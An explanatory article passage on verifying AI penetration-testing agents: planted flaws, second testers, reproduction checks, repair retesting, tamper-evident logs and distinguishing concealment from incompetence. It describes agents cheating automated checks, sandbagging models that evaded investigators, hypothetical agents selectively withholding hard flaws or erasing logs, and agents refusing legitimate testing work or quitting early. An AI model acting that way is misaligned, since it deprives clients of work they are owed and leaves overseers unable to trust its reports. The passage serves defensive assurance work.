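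Planting flaws takes expert time and is best done in a separate copy of the system, because real attackers could exploit a serious flaw planted in a live one. The list of known flaws used for scoring also needs updating. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) scored agents against 108 known flaws in three practice applications. They recommend that experts regularly review reports that match nothing on the list, because some will describe real flaws that are missing from it.

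### A second independent tester

A client can also have someone else test the same system and compare the reports. This covers real flaws as well as planted ones, but honest testers often report different flaws. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals test a university network of about 8,000 machines. Together they found 49 distinct flaws, but no one found more than 13, and most flaws were found by only one or two people. Each person had at most ten hours, rather than the usual week or two, so findings from longer tests would probably overlap more.

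The overlap between two reports can also help estimate how many flaws both testers missed. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes this method, called the Lincoln index. If one tester reports *a* flaws, the other reports *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *c*. Two reports of 12 and 10 flaws with 6 in common suggest a total of 20. The testers have found 16 of these, so they have missed an estimated 4.

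An agent that withholds only hard-to-find flaws would defeat this estimate. Suppose a system has ten easy flaws and ten hard ones. The agent finds all twenty but reports only the easy ones, and a second tester finds eight of those. The estimate is 10 × 8 / 8 = 10, which suggests that the client has the complete list, although ten hard flaws remain. Two honest testers who both overlooked the hard flaws would produce the same misleading estimate. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate.

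Running the same agent again is cheaper than hiring another tester. Lin and colleagues paid about $291 to run the cheaper version of their agent ARTEMIS for 16 hours, or $18 an hour, while a professional costs about $60 an hour. Repeated runs can also find many more flaws. In tests by Conde and colleagues, combining three runs of the testing system Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly doubled the share of known flaws it found, so an average single run must have missed roughly half of them or more. But PentAGI, another testing system using the same model, accumulated so many false reports over three runs that its combined score fell below its average for a single run.

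Repeated runs of one model may miss the same flaws, and a model inclined to withhold a flaw may do so every time. A different kind of tool gives a more independent check. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) compared an AI agent with a scanner from the security vendor Snyk that applies fixed rules to source code. The scanner found 16 flaws that the agent missed, and the agent found 12 that the scanner missed. The scanner took eight minutes to check 20 applications. It cannot choose to withhold a finding, but it is weaker on flaws that span several files, including access control flaws.

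### Reproducing findings and retesting repairs

Reproducing each reported flaw exposes findings that an agent has invented or exaggerated. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt explains how the security company XBOW does this with ordinary code instead of a model. XBOW hides a random string where an attacker should not be able to read it, and an agent that returns the string has proved it got in. For other flaws, the agent supplies evidence that a program can replay, such as two web requests, one that should make a database pause for one second and another that should make it pause for five.

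Someone has to write these checks, and agents have cheated them. One check looked for a message that an attack should produce in a web browser, and an agent produced the message without exploiting a real flaw. Flaws in an application's own rules, such as which customer may see which invoice, are also hard to check automatically.

Reproducing an agent's findings does not reveal flaws missing from its report. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (Dos Santos, 2026) describes a testing system that confirms a finding only when there is evidence for it. The system reported no confirmed findings on a practice website known to contain a serious database flaw. It had followed its rules, but a client would have received the same report from an agent that was hiding the flaw.

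For repairs, the obvious check is to run the original attack again, but this is too weak. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, gave 11 agents 213 flaws to repair and checked the results in three steps. These are the pass rates of the three best agents:

| Check | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The original attack no longer works | 97–98% |
| Related attacks also fail | 76–82% |
| Related attacks fail and the program still works correctly | 57–59% |

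Many failed repairs blocked the attack where the program crashed but didn't fix the underlying error. Shen and colleagues generated related attacks with about 20 minutes of automated search per flaw, which most clients could also do. The third check is harder to copy because it compares the program with a correctly repaired version, which a client doesn't have. The client can compare the program with its unrepaired version instead, but this is a weaker check.

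Other measurements also show that passing one retest is weak evidence that a repair works. In *P2Patch* (2026), 41% of runs produced a repair that blocked the first attack but failed against another attack on the same flaw. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports that in 92 of 524 rounds of testing, at least one other attack succeeded after a repair had stopped the original one.

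None of these studies instructed the agents to sabotage their repairs. Human programmers also publish incomplete fixes, and *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists examples from the widely used Python packages PyYAML, Pillow and Django. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence of sabotage. Retesting is still useful protection because the client can reject a failed repair without knowing whether the failure was deliberate.

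### Comparing the clean-up with the log

After a test, the operator can list every file, account and key the agent created and check that each is gone. This takes little work if the log is complete, and it would reveal a forgotten login as well as one left on purpose. The agent must not be able to change the log. *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Practice of System Penetration Testing* (2025) lists erasing system logs as one of the tester's clean-up duties, but an agent that did so would destroy evidence of what it had left behind.

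Dos Santos proposes a log in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that changing or removing an entry causes a mismatch. Someone able to rewrite the whole log could recompute every fingerprint, so the operator also needs to store some of them elsewhere. The software dos Santos tested detected altered and missing entries but did not yet store fingerprints outside the system.

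A log can be incomplete even if no one has altered it. If the agent starts a program on the client's server and that program later creates an account, the log may show only the command that started the program. Comparing the server's accounts and files before and after the test would catch some of these changes.

None of these checks would show that the agent had passed its findings to someone else, because the report it gave the client could still be complete and correct. Limiting the agent's outbound connections and recording what it sends are better suited to that problem.

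### Telling concealment from incompetence

An agent that fails to report a flaw may have been unable to find it, which calls for a better agent, or may have hidden it, which calls for an investigation of everything the agent has delivered. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the best test of whether investigators can tell the two apart, and the results were discouraging. One team trained two models to underperform on certain tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging, and prepared three harmless models with odd habits as decoys. A second team spent 160 person-hours examining the five models and classified only one correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one of the two that were underperforming.

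The investigators then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and they got two of the five right. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The sandbagging models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it, so there was no plan for the investigators to read. The tests did have clear right answers, however, and Taylor and colleagues note that sandbagging may be harder to detect in open-ended work.

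Giving an agent hints has a similar weakness. Lin and colleagues chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave ARTEMIS varying amounts of help to find them. It found each one at least once. They concluded that ARTEMIS could carry out the attacks but mainly had trouble recognising where to look. But an agent that had concealed the flaws could have produced the same results by reporting them when asked.

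Some agents withhold effort openly. In the same study, Claude Code and another testing system refused the job and reported nothing, although the same underlying models did not refuse when run in ARTEMIS. OpenAI's Codex said it was finished in under 20 minutes. A client can see and respond to a refusal or a very short run, but a selective omission is much harder to detect and address.

*Propensities Please* (2026) counts a wrong answer as deliberate underperformance only if a judge who reads the whole record, including the reasoning, finds that the model gave it on purpose. In security work, this rule would protect honest agents from suspicion over ordinary misses, but it would fail to catch saboteurs whose reasoning does not reveal the decision.

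Without such an admission, the most incriminating evidence would be a report that left out a serious flaw the agent's tools had clearly shown. Even this omission can be innocent. One of the professionals on the university network noted a vulnerable server but never returned to it or reported it. A client would have better grounds for suspicion if an agent repeatedly confirmed serious flaws and then omitted them, especially flaws that its reviewers were unlikely to find.

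Some models withheld answers in these experiments because researchers had trained or instructed them to. The experiments therefore don't measure how often agents hide flaws in commercial penetration tests, and without that rate a client cannot calculate how likely it is that an agent deliberately left a flaw out of its report.
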